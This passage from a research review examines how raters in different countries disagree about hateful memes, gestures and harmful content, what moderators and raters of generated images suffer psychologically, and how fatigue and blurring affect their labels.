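In the same comparison, mixed groups disagreed on 21% of the memes and pairs of countries on 26%, so roughly four-fifths of the disagreement between countries would have appeared regardless of nationality. This estimate probably understates the effect of nationality a little, because the mixed groups contained people from different countries who disagreed with each other. Two separate panels from the same country would be a better baseline.

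Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) had earlier made the same comparison for text in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. Their dataset, CREHate, contains 1,580 English posts, each with five ratings from each of Australia, the UK, the US, Singapore and South Africa. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, and mixed groups on 81%. Australia and the UK agreed on 83.7%, more than the mixed groups, while Singapore and South Africa agreed on only 74.0%.

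All the posts were in English, so translation can't explain those gaps, but recruitment might. Lee and colleagues recruited their Australian, British and South African raters on one website, their American raters on a second and their Singaporean raters on a third. The Singaporean raters' labels differed most from the others, and the people who use that third website may differ from other raters in ways unrelated to Singapore.

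In the meme study, agreement also varied by topic. The USA and Germany agreed most on every topic.

| Topic | Memes | Average agreement | USA and Germany | Lowest pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religion | 61 | 78% | 83% | USA and India, 74% |
| Ethnicity | 81 | 77% | 81% | USA and India, 70% |
| Police and feminism | 44 | 75% | 77% | USA and China, 61% |
| Nationality | 95 | 69% | 72% | USA and India, 62% |
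| Transgender people | 19 | 61% | 73% | USA and China, 42% |

The panels in the last row agreed on only 8 of 19 memes (42%). Two panels tossing coins would agree half the time on average, and would agree on 8 or fewer of 19 about one time in three. The nationality figure is based on five times as many memes, so it is better evidence that some topics divide countries more than others.

### Missing knowledge or different values?

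Raters may label a meme "not hate speech" because they don't know what it refers to, or because they understand the reference and find it acceptable. In the first case, a developer can explain the local reference to the raters or hire people who already know it. If raters understand the reference and still disagree, someone has to decide whose judgment the label should follow.

One meme in the study was captioned "just in time for new year in cologne", and only the German panel called it hateful. After New Year's Eve 2015, the police in Cologne received about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them about sexual offences, and a fierce argument about refugees followed. Someone who has never heard of that night may see only a joke about a holiday. CREHate includes a similar case, a joke about trees in Harlem that likens Black people to monkeys. Only the South African panel didn't call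 it hateful, possibly because its members didn't know that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York.

To find out why the USA and India disagreed, the meme researchers recruited seven people who spoke Hindi and English, had been born in one country and lived in the other. These people looked at memes with conflicting labels and wrote down what they thought the reason was. The researchers sorted the answers into six themes:

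- Sensitivity about minority groups, and social norms, together made up 53.6% of the reasons. One person explained that Americans could see a meme as mocking a person of colour, while brown people are not a marginalised group in India.
- Historical context, and stereotypes that don't exist in the other country, made up 31%.
- Ambiguity about what counts as hate speech made up 10.3%.
- Translation errors made up 5.2%.

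The researchers count the first two lines as cultural and conclude that culture accounts for about 85% of the reasons. This is hard to reconcile with their own random-group test. Mixed groups disagreed on 21% of memes, while the USA and India disagreed on 33%, so up to two-thirds of the conflicting labels could have come from ordinary disagreement between small panels. People asked why two countries disagree tend to look for a cultural reason, and they can probably find one for most memes.

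The themes also don't separate knowledge from values. Failing to recognize a stereotype reflects a lack of knowledge, and social norms mostly reflect values, but history could involve either. Because the study reports the themes in pairs, it supports at most the claim that differing values probably explain much of the disagreement.

An "I don't understand" button may not solve the problem. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) offered one to 4,309 people in 21 countries who rated the offensiveness of English social-media comments. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania used it for about 6% of the comments, people in Latin America and the Arab countries for 3%, and people in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese-speaking and neighbouring countries for 2%.

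Americans are unlikely to have understood English comments less well than people in China did. Fluent readers may be quicker to notice that they are missing something, or people working in a second language may be less willing to admit it. In either case, not everyone who misunderstands a comment will press the button. Someone who takes the Cologne meme for a holiday joke has no reason to. Davani and colleagues excluded the button presses from their analysis, but the remaining ratings may still include many from people who misread a comment without knowing it.

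A more direct test would be to explain the local meaning to half of the raters in each country. If their ratings then moved towards those of the local raters, missing knowledge would explain that part of the original gap. Any remaining gap would be better evidence of different values.

### Gestures that offend in one place

A picture of a hand gesture can be harmless in one country and insulting in another. In the US, for example, people cross their fingers to wish someone luck, but in parts of Vietnam the same gesture can deeply offend women.

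In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 288 combinations of gesture and country, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries. They took the first combinations from travel advice, etiquette guides and anthropological studies on where gestures offend. They then added ratings for the US and Canada, and had language models suggest countries where gestures that offend Americans might be acceptable. The 268 raters came from 18 regions. For each combination, about five raters from the country's region saw two photographs and a description of the gesture, then chose "hateful", "offensive", "rude", "not offensive" or "unsure". They also wrote what the gesture means in that country.

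All five raters for Turkey called the "OK" sign hateful because it is used as an insult to gay men. Four of the five raters for France called the quenelle, which resembles a Nazi salute, hateful. Ten of the 25 gestures had a harmless or friendly meaning in the US.

Raters from the same region also often disagreed with each other. The published counts imply that on at least 98 of the 288 combinations, one rater called the gesture rude or worse and another called it acceptable. Because of this disagreement, Yerukola and colleagues don't use majority votes. They treat a gesture as offensive in a country if three raters find it at least rude, or if a single rater calls it hateful. The second condition protects a minority that only one rater knows about, but it also lets one mistaken rater decide the label.

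Because of this design, the ratings are better evidence of what people know than of what they feel. Raters judged whether other people in the country could take offence, and crowd raters of generated images gave higher scores when answering for others than for themselves. Many raters in this study also judged a country that wasn't their own. They came from 51 countries and covered 85, so at least 34 countries had no local rater. Someone from Indonesia, for example, may know less about Vietnamese gestures than they could learn from a good travel guide.

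The photographs were real, but generated pictures raise the same problem. When the researchers asked the image model DALL·E 3 to show gestures in countries where they offend, it refused only 10.7% of the requests. One of the resulting pictures showed a smiling person with crossed fingers, which a rater in the US would have no reason to flag.

### How countries rank sexual and violent content

The meme studies concern hate. For sexual and violent content, the main international evidence comes from surveys that described harms in words, without pictures. The broadest is *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021), which covered 66 kinds of harmful content and 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries.

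Each person read about a random half of the 66 harms, such as a post calling the people of some country insects. For each one, they named a fine for whoever posted it and an amount Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers put everyone's amounts on a common scale, averaged them and ranked the harms in each country. The table gives the median rank of the harms in each of four survey topics, where 1 is the most severe and 66 the least.

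| Country | Harm to children and other vulnerable groups | Violence | Sexual content | Spam and platform abuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USA | 5.5 | 23 | 32 | 59.5 |
| Brazil | 9 | 27 | 39.5 | 59.5 |
| Egypt | 18.5 | 43 | 21.5 | 61.5 |
| India | 13 | 43 | 30.5 | 57.5 |
| Indonesia | 16 | 42 | 37.5 | 56.5 |
| Philippines | 9 | 46 | 32 | 57.5 |
| Turkey | 9 | 41 | 37.5 | 61.5 |
| Vietnam | 18 | 40 | 43.5 | 56.5 |

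Countries largely agreed on which of the 66 harms ranked highest and lowest, but differed more on those in the middle, which include much sexual and violent content. Americans and Brazilians ranked violence well above sexual content, while Egyptians did the opposite. Across the full list, the correlation between two countries' rankings ranged from 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) to 0.89 (India and the Philippines), where 1 means an identical order.

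Some individual harms ranked very differently in different countries. Pictures of mutilated people ranked 39 places higher in one country than in another, and adult sexual activity ranked 43 places higher. The largest gap was 45 places, for both sexualised content about minors and depictions of self-injury.

Each harm received only about 100 ratings per country, and Jiang and colleagues did not test whether countries differed more than randomly mixed groups of raters would. In the US data, a harm's severity score is about 3% higher than that of the harm ranked one place below it, so chance could shift a harm by several places. Chance is a less likely explanation for a gap of 40 places.

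The ranks show priorities within a country, not how strongly people object. Egyptians ranked sexual content higher than Americans did, but the scaling removed any information about whether they would impose a larger fine for it than Americans would. A rater who sees one generated picture at a time doesn't have to rank it against spam or drug sales, so the differences in rank may not appear in the same form in safety labels.

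The survey also casts doubt on the short scales that raters of generated images usually use. The same people rated how upsetting each harm was from 1 to 5. Americans' score for the worst harm (images of child exploitation) was 1.9 times their score for the mildest (clickbait). When they could set a hypothetical fine of any amount, the fine for the worst harm was 15 times the fine for the mildest. People can exaggerate when a fine is hypothetical, but a scale that stops at 5 doesn't let them show that one image is far worse than another.

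### Sexual deepfakes: agreement across ten countries

For *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed 16,693 adults in Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain and the US in 2023. They asked about "deepfake pornography", in which AI puts a real person's face into a sexual video without their consent. The polling firm YouGov set quotas for age, gender and location, so the samples resemble the countries' populations much more closely than the usual crowd raters do.

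People rated how much they agreed that nobody should get upset if someone makes such a video of them without permission, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Average ratings ranged from 1.4 in Denmark and Spain to 1.8 in Australia, South Korea and the US, and the median was 1 in every country. In all ten countries, people also leaned towards making it a crime to create, share or view these videos.

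Respondents did distinguish between acts. On a scale from −2 (certain that the act should be legal) to 2 (certain that it should be criminal), sharing a deepfake of an ordinary person scored 0.68 points higher than watching one. Sharing real intimate images without consent scored 0.27 points higher than sharing deepfakes. Whether the victim was a celebrity made almost no difference.

The survey seems to show larger national differences in the optional comments. Among people who left one, 60.8% in France condemned deepfake pornography, compared with 25.7% in South Korea and 27.8% in the Netherlands. Two researchers sorted the comments into themes, and their agreement in a trial round was very low for every theme (Cohen's kappa between 0.14 and 0.23). They then discussed and revised the themes but didn't report a new kappa. Comments that don't condemn deepfakes don't necessarily approve of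 them either. Half of the Dutch comments expressed fear of the technology, the highest share of any country.

The close agreement on the survey's main questions may not extend to ratings of pictures. The questions stated that the victim hadn't consented, which is what makes these videos harmful. A rater looking at a generated nude can't tell whether it shows a real person or whether that person consented. People in ten countries may share a principle and still label the same picture differently because they guess differently about consent.

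The choice of countries also matters. Six of the ten are in Europe, and none is in Africa, the Middle East or South Asia. In the eight-country survey, Egyptians ranked the sharing of intimate images without consent as relatively severe, while Americans and Brazilians ranked it lower.

### Country as a stand-in for culture

All of these studies group people by country or region, mainly because that is easy to record. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this hides divisions within a country, such as those between Singapore's ethnic groups. Their Australian and British panels labelled a post hateful for describing Malays as "holier than thou", but their Singaporean panel did not. Most Singaporeans are ethnically Chinese, and a panel of five Malay Singaporeans might have voted differently. In the US and the UK, ratings of generated images also differed by the rater's ethnicity.

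People in the same country can also hold different values. Davani and colleagues gave their raters a questionnaire about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, and grouped the raters into six groups by their answers. The groups mixed raters from different regions, though in uneven proportions. Researchers who record values this way can test whether ratings from Egypt and Brazil still differ when the raters hold similar values.

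National panels may also differ in ways that have little to do with culture. In the meme study, about 94% of the Indian raters and 93% of the Chinese raters had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 54% of the Americans. Around seven in ten German and Indian raters were under 30, but only three in ten Americans were. Differences in age and education could therefore explain some of the gap between the USA and India. The researchers could have checked this by comparing only raters of similar age and education, although with 66 Indian raters the groups would have been small.

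Living conditions are another possible cause. The University of Michigan's *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment* describes a survey in which people who had little trust in others or felt unsafe in their neighbourhood tended to see more harm in online harassment. A country could therefore have higher harm scores because its streets are more dangerous, and the scores might change if the streets became safer.

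Language also makes it hard to compare ratings across countries. Translating a study's material may change what the words mean. Raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur applied "contentment" to different facial expressions, and terms such as "hateful" or "offensive" could vary in the same way. Studies that keep everything in English, as D3CODE did, can only recruit people who read it well, an unusual minority in Brazil or Egypt. The severity survey used professional translators, but its list of harms came from the rules of American social-media companies. Jiang and colleagues point out that people elsewhere may suffer harms missing from such a list.

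The source of the material also affects how much countries agree. CREHate combines posts from an older, mostly American collection with posts that the researchers gathered using slurs and topics from the other four countries. Pairs of countries agreed on 80.5% of the posts from the older collection and 76.2% of the others. The 300 memes came from a mainly English-language website, so the countries might have disagreed more about a set that included memes from Indian or Chinese websites.

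### Ratings of generated images from several countries

None of these studies had people in several countries rate the same generated images for harm. The closest, *CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), collected 10,911 ratings of 3,637 generated images from people in ten countries. The images showed everyday scenes such as weddings, greetings and prayers, and the main question was whether the models had depicted the culture correctly. Raters could also flag stereotypes, and did so most often for Asian countries, particularly Japan and Iran.

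Each image went only to three raters from the country it was meant to show. This is sensible for finding mistakes, since a Polish rater may not notice what is wrong with a picture of an Iranian family at prayer. But the high number of flags from Iran could then have two explanations. The models may draw Iranians in a more stereotyped way than they draw Germans, or Iranian raters may be quicker to object. Showing the Iranian pictures to German raters as well, and the German ones to Iranian raters, would help distinguish these explanations.

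Agreement within each country's panel was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32 for how well an image matched its prompt and 0.36 for its overall score. Nayak and colleagues list several other multi-country datasets of generated images. One has 67,620 ratings from 30 countries, but those ratings measure the images' cultural accuracy, not harm.

The meme results therefore remain the best guide to what a multi-country test of generated images might find, but they could overstate or understate the disagreement between countries. Generated images usually have no caption, which removes translation as a source of disagreement. But without a caption to identify the target of an insult, raters would depend more on what they already know about the place and people shown.

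## What does rating harmful content do to the raters?

Most research on how harmful material affects the people who judge it is about content moderators, who review real social-media posts and decide which to remove. In the most detailed study, about a quarter of moderators reported enough symptoms to suggest post-traumatic stress and nearly half reported enough to suggest depression, but clinical interviews found far fewer cases. Researchers have hardly studied the health of people who rate generated media. Even for moderators, *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few recent studies and little agreement on what to measure.

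### Questionnaires and clinical interviews

In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied two groups. The first was 166 moderators who worked for international contractors and were recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material, and about two-thirds had to review child abuse. The second group, from the Seattle area, included 19 moderators and, for comparison, 26 people who did technical support or labelled ordinary data. Microsoft funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis.

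Everyone filled in the same questionnaires. The Seattle group also had interviews with trainee clinical psychologists, whose ratings licensed psychologists reviewed.

| | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison group (26) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post-traumatic stress, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Post-traumatic stress, by interview | no interviews | 1 person | nobody |
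| Depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | no interviews | 3 people | nobody |
| Physical symptoms such as headaches | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

(The study also gives 47.8% for post-traumatic stress among international moderators, but that is the share among the 90 people who reported a traumatic event.)

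Five of the 19 US moderators scored above the questionnaire's cutoff for post-traumatic stress, but interviewers diagnosed the disorder in only one. The questionnaire score measures the total severity of certain symptoms over the past two weeks. Interviewers also check whether the symptoms stem from a trauma and occur in the combination required for a diagnosis. Someone who sleeps badly and can't concentrate because of depression or money worries may therefore score above the cutoff without having the disorder.

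The questionnaire figure is best read as the share of moderators who report many symptoms, and the interview figure as a better guide to how many have the disorder. Most of the US moderators also weren't close to a diagnosis. The interviewers scored severity on a scale that went up to 80, but the average was about 5 and nobody scored above 16.

One person in 19 is still a very imprecise estimate, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 26%. It is also weak evidence about the international moderators, who earned much less and whom nobody interviewed.

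The comparison between the two US groups is weaker than the study's summary suggests. Gauthier and colleagues report that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but this figure is based on three cases among moderators and none in the other group. If the job made no difference, all three people with a disorder would be moderators about 7% of the time. Moderators were also more likely to have had major depression at some point (11 of 19, against 7 of 26), but some of those episodes may have come before the job.

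In the study, interviewers also rated the moderators' post-traumatic symptoms as far more severe than the comparison group's, partly because of how the symptoms were scored. The interviewers rated symptoms only in people who had a qualifying trauma, which can include repeated exposure to disturbing material at work. All 19 moderators qualified, but only one person in the comparison group did, so the other 25 scored zero. On the questionnaires, the two groups did not differ significantly in post-traumatic stress or depression.

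### Does more exposure cause more distress?

In both groups, the number of hours a day people spent on distressing material did not predict how severe their symptoms were. Negative thoughts such as "I am a failure" were the most consistent predictor. They also predicted symptoms three months later in the US group, as did avoidant coping (dealing with stress through denial, distraction or drink, for example).

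Among the international moderators, those who were more upset by intrusive memories (unwanted images from work that come back later) also had worse symptoms. This link was not significant in the smaller US group, and intrusive memories didn't predict symptoms three months later in either group.

These results don't show that exposure is harmless. Most of the moderators spent a similar amount of time on distressing material, typically two or three hours a day, so there was little variation to study. The analysis also adjusted for distress over intrusive memories. If exposure causes those memories and the memories cause the symptoms, adjusting for them removes part of the effect of exposure from the estimate.

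The result for negative thoughts is less informative than it looks, because thinking "I am a failure" is close to being a symptom of depression. The three-month analysis didn't adjust for how ill people were at the start, so people who were depressed both times would make negative thoughts look like a warning sign even if those thoughts were part of the same illness.

Three surveys found that moderators who reported seeing distressing material more often were more distressed. The first, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, was anonymous and online. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, repeated it at a single company. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, surveyed African moderators of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and interviewed 15 of them. All three surveys measured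 distress on a ten-question scale scored from 0 to 40.

| Survey | Respondents | How they were reached | Distress and exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* | 167 completed it | social media and professional networks | higher with daily exposure than with less than monthly |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 of about 200 staff | through their employer | 4.7 points higher with daily exposure than with rare exposure |
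| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 | moderators' online groups | 0.9 points higher for each step on a seven-step scale |

The last two results are similar in size, since six steps of 0.9 points add up to a 5.4-point difference between the lowest and highest exposure. In Spence and DeMarco's data, people who saw distressing material daily were noticeably more distressed, while those who saw it weekly or monthly were hardly more distressed than people who saw it less often.

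The study by Gauthier and colleagues may have found no effect because all the moderators in its samples already did the work regularly, so it couldn't compare daily exposure with rare exposure. Moving from rare to daily exposure could do harm even if moving from two hours a day to four makes little further difference.

However, distress may also affect how people answer. Spence and DeMarco counted exposure to material that the moderators themselves found distressing, and someone who is already anxious will probably find more material distressing.

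In the first survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer significant once the analysis included supportive colleagues, feedback about how the work helps users, and guilt about taking breaks. This suggests that working conditions matter, but it doesn't prove that good colleagues protect people, because the published analysis doesn't test whether exposure is less harmful to moderators with supportive colleagues. Guilt about breaks might also be a symptom of distress.

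The effects of working conditions and exposure are difficult to separate in these studies because they measured everything at about the same time, and only after moderators had started the job. A study that measured moderators' health before they started, and then randomly varied their hours or support, could separate the two.

### Pay, quotas and secrecy

The African moderators had an average distress score of 21.9, about twice the average of 10.7 at Spence and DeMarco's company. Some of this gap comes from who answered, because Abdelkadir and colleagues reached people through moderators' own online groups, and 62% of the respondents had already left the job. The current TikTok moderators, who averaged 17.2, are a fairer comparison.

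The remaining gap of more than six points can't be attributed to working conditions alone, because the two groups also differed in exposure. Two-thirds of the African respondents saw distressing material several times a day, while only 29% of the company's staff saw it at least daily.

Former TikTok moderators in the African survey had an average distress score of 21.1, higher than that of current moderators. Abdelkadir and colleagues treat this as evidence of lasting harm. It could also mean that the most distressed people leave, or that losing the job causes distress. Former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who hadn't.

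The 15 interviews show how working conditions might add to the effect of the content, though they can't show how common a problem is. Some people had applied for jobs advertised as customer service or translation and learned what the work was only when training began. Many had moved to another country for the job, and their work permits expired while the employer's application for a longer one was pending; one man said his heart fails when he sees a police officer.

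Moderators also described quotas and constant monitoring. One had to review 20 videos an hour, and when he finished early he kept refreshing an empty queue so the software would record him as busy. Another estimated that two therapists served more than 200 people on a shift.

Secrecy agreements made it harder for moderators to find help elsewhere, because they weren't allowed to talk about what they had seen. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, international moderators who had told fewer people about their job had more severe symptoms. Keeping the job to themselves may make symptoms worse, but people who feel ill also tend to withdraw. The US group didn't show the same pattern.

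The evidence on counselling is more consistent. All the African interviewees complained that sessions weren't confidential, and some said that what they told a counsellor had reached their managers. At Spence and DeMarco's company, staff who worried about confidentiality were clearly more distressed than those who didn't. But 61% of staff there said the wellbeing service made them feel valued or heard.

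*Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025), by the labour-rights organisation Equidem, draws on a larger set of interviews, with 113 moderators and AI trainers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. They described post-traumatic stress, drug dependency, secrecy agreements and punishment for speaking out. This testimony is good evidence that such things happen, but it can't establish how many workers are affected or whether the content caused an illness.

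Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites an Equidem survey that recorded 60 incidents of psychological harm among 76 workers. One person can report several incidents, so the count doesn't show how many of the workers were harmed.

Two of the companies Equidem named responded to its claims, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for them. Meta said it requires contractors to provide trained support on site around the clock. Meta's reply doesn't contradict the African moderators' accounts, because a contractor can meet that requirement with only two therapists for a whole shift, or with a counsellor who reports to management.

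Low pay can make it hard for people to leave the job or afford outside therapy, as some of the African moderators reported. But higher pay doesn't seem to prevent the harm. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, 79% of the international moderators earned $30,000 a year or less, while 58% of the US moderators earned $90,000 or more. Similar shares of the two groups passed the questionnaire cutoffs, although 19 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

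### The contractors who compare Copilot's images

The best account of people who rate generated images for a living is *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media. Cox obtained instructions, real prompts and pictures, and message-board posts from contractors who work on Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. At least several hundred people do this work.

A contractor sees a user's request, the uploaded photo and two edited versions of it, then picks the better edit. Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026) lists the criteria: whether the edit follows the request, whether it leaves the rest of the picture alone, whether it has visible errors, and how good it is overall. None of the criteria is about harm. Contractors are told to trust their first impression.

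Many of the requests are sexual. Users asked Copilot to shorten a woman's skirt or enlarge her breasts, and the contractors had to judge which edit did this better. Other contractors reported pro-anorexia content and a prompt that seemed designed to produce a suggestive picture of young girls. One worker told Cox that faces are never blurred and that many of the requests are "dubiously consensual". Microsoft replied that it uses customer data as described in its terms of use, including to improve its products.

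The documents are strong evidence that contractors see this material and that some object to it. They don't show what share of requests is sexual or how many contractors suffer lasting effects. People who post in a thread about disturbing prompts are probably more upset than their colleagues, and nobody gave the contractors a health questionnaire.

Their work could also be harder to bear than moderation. A moderator who removes an abusive picture can feel that the work protects someone, and moderators who get feedback about the good they do tend to be less distressed. A Copilot contractor who thinks an edit abuses the woman in the photo still has to choose the more successful version. Psychologists use "moral injury" to mean the harm people suffer when they take part in or witness something that violates their morals. The contractors' complaints fit that description, though a few posts aren't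 enough to show that any of them has suffered it.

Much of the other evidence about generated media comes from red teamers, who try to make AI systems produce harmful output and then judge the results. Interviewees for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that most of their companies offered no formal psychological support, so they relied on each other or kept quiet. In *Going PLACES* (2026), students looked for prompts that make image models produce harmful pictures, and the organisers warned them in person that some results might be distressing. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that there is little psychological research on red teamers' mental health, even though they have to invent harmful material as well as look at it.

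### Do findings about moderators apply to raters of generated images?

Generated images probably do less harm to raters than real ones, because nobody was hurt to make a wholly generated picture of a beating. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023), in *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators*, interviewed 11 people who had reviewed real images of child sexual abuse. One of them coped by thinking of the material as "something like a TV series". Raters who know that an image is generated don't have to pretend that it isn't real.

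The definition of post-traumatic stress disorder may not cover generated images of events that never happened. It includes exposure through pictures at work, but only if the pictures show details of a traumatic event. A rater who has nightmares about a generated image of a fictional event might therefore not qualify for the diagnosis, and a study that counted only formal diagnoses could miss some of the harm.

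Raters also often have much less exposure than moderators. The crowd raters in the DIVE study judged about 50 prompt-image pairs each, while moderators may spend several hours on distressing material every working day. But some rating of generated media takes much longer. The three experts who judged 32,592 generated videos for *Multi2AV-Safety* would have needed about 90 hours each at ten seconds per video, and most of those videos were harmful. The five raters of the *AnimalFarm* images judged more than 5,000 pictures each on average, nearly all of them hateful.

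A picture can be hard to look at even when the rater knows it is generated. Some of the crowd raters in *Just a strange pic* found the images frightening, though their comments don't show whether the fear lasted. The Copilot contractors also know that the edits are generated, but they are looking at a photo of a real woman whom a real user wanted undressed.

One of the 11 moderators said that colleagues who handled adult nudity, bullying or election misinformation were less likely to quit than those who handled worse material, because the work traumatised them less. So a rater who mostly sees nudity and mild stereotypes may be at less risk than one who sees gore or sexualised children, whether or not the pictures are real.

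Findings about moderators' working conditions probably apply to raters of generated media better than findings about the images do. Secrecy agreements stop raters from talking to friends about their work, and unreliable pay worries them, whether the images are real or generated. Some conditions may be worse for crowd raters than for moderators with an employer. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) notes that crowd workers are less likely to have an HR department or access to counselling, and have little recourse if a task harms them.

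A fairly simple experiment could test how much it matters whether people think an image is real. Researchers could show two groups of willing adults the same moderately disturbing pictures, tell only one group that the pictures were generated, and count intrusive memories in both groups over the following week. This wouldn't reproduce years of full-time work, but it would show whether knowing that pictures are generated protects people at all.

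### Who sees the worst material?

Companies often outsource this work to countries where other jobs are scarce. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, reports that data workers are concentrated in poorer countries with high youth unemployment and weak regulation. These workers can't easily refuse a task. They may also see more disturbing material as automation advances. *Locating Risk* (2025) argues that software takes over routine labelling and leaves people with the sensitive cases. Automated judges could reverse this only if developers also used them for the worst material.

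Exposure can also shift from some workers to others within a company. In the interviews for *Organization Matters*, red teamers described teams that tested for AI-generated pornography and were mostly male at first. Men who said they were uncomfortable moved to other work or left, and managers replaced them with women until women did all of it. In this case, the complaints changed who saw the pornography without reducing how much people had to see. The account comes from a few interviewees, so it can't show how widespread the practice is.

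Researchers sometimes rate the harmful content themselves, as the *UnsafeBench* team and Xu and colleagues did. This spares other people the exposure, but it also means that only a few specialists decide the labels.

Getting better labels can therefore harm the people who provide them. If developers rely on Black raters to judge most of the racist images and on women to judge most of the sexual abuse, these raters will spend their working day looking at attacks on people like themselves. Developers could hire more raters from each group so that each person sees fewer of these images, which would also show more accurately how much the group's members disagree.

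## Do exposure and protective measures change the ratings?

Looking at harmful pictures for hours could affect raters' labels as well as the raters themselves. Raters may get used to gore and score it lower, or get tired and click carelessly. Those who find the pictures hardest to bear may skip them or quit, and a protective display may hide details that raters need to choose the right label. Most of these effects are plausible but untested. The main exception is blurring. In one experiment, strong blur that raters couldn't remove lowered their accuracy by 27 percentage points, while blur they could remove made no clear difference.

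### Getting used to the material

A rater who has become less sensitive to violence would give the same picture a lower harm score late in a project than early on. Random order limits this bias. Rastogi and colleagues shuffled the DIVE pairs before dividing them among the raters, so a gradual decline in sensitivity should lower all the averages a little without favouring particular pictures.

The problem is worse if the same raters judge one model's pictures in March and another's in April. If their scores drop by 0.3 points in between, the second model will look safer even if its pictures are just as harmful. That drop would be larger than the gap between women's and men's average scores in DIVE (0.23).

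No study has tested whether ratings of generated media drift like this, and the related evidence is mixed. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* that a rating in three datasets depends partly on the items before it, and that those items can raise or lower it. The rater in the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* who scored texts lower after a run of strong ones may have been comparing each text with those around it. This comparison effect should fade after a few milder items, sooner than habituation would.

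Practice can also make raters notice more. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, one of the raters who labelled 1,000 sentences reported becoming more alert to some uses over time. The researchers measured drift by showing each rater 40 early items again later in the batch, under new identifiers.

The same method would work for harm ratings, though people may remember a gory picture better than a sentence and repeat their first answer. Researchers could avoid this with generated media, because a model can make several similar pictures from one prompt. They could show half of the raters version A early and version B late, and the other half the reverse.

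### Tired raters

The closest evidence on fatigue over a long project comes from a study of tweet labeling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement (Randolph's kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

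The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under nine by the sixth batch. This doesn't explain the fall in agreement, because they sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement fell most after their speed had levelled off.

Abdulmumin and colleagues also looked for "autopilot", in which a rater gives the same label many times in a row. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because a careful rater labelling tweets in random order would have an average run of about 1.6 with these label frequencies. In a set where 95% of the images are hateful, a careful rater's average run would be about ten.

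Timing predicted agreement best. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. The first figure is surprisingly high, because negative and neutral tweets are hard to tell apart. Students who labelled a tweet at the same time may have been sitting together and discussing it. If so, these discussions partly inflated agreement in the early batches, and the later fall overstates the effect of fatigue.

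Quotas could make raters more careless. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) describes both quotas and constant accuracy checks as sources of pressure. A rater who must get through 20 videos an hour will probably miss some subtle harms, but measuring the effect would require giving the same videos to raters with and without a quota.

Careless answers may also be biased towards "safe". The five test items in DIVE were all harmless pictures, so someone who clicked "not at all harmful" every time would have passed them all. Rastogi and colleagues therefore manually checked the work of anyone who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times. A plainly violent test picture would catch such raters more directly, but every rater would see another unpleasant image.

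Shorter shifts might protect raters and improve their labels. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) recommends at most three hours of rating a day, with regular breaks and meetings, and describes precautions like these as enough to protect raters' mental health. This is doubtful, since the international moderators studied by Gauthier and colleagues averaged three hours a day on distressing material and many still reported serious symptoms.

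### What greyscale and blurring do

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested protective displays on Google moderators in 2019. According to Lewitzka and Takarangi (2026), the moderators worked with unaltered images for two weeks and then with altered ones for two weeks. The altered images were in greyscale for 76 moderators and blurred for 37. Greyscale improved positive mood and blur reduced it, while negative mood didn't change in either group. The moderators found blur frustrating to work with.

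Das, Dang and Lease (2020) report in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* that moderators who viewed images in greyscale still flagged the most violent ones effectively. These moderators could switch the colour back on, so the result doesn't show that colour is unnecessary. They had all seen the ordinary images first, so other changes at work, or an expectation that greyscale would help, could have affected their mood.

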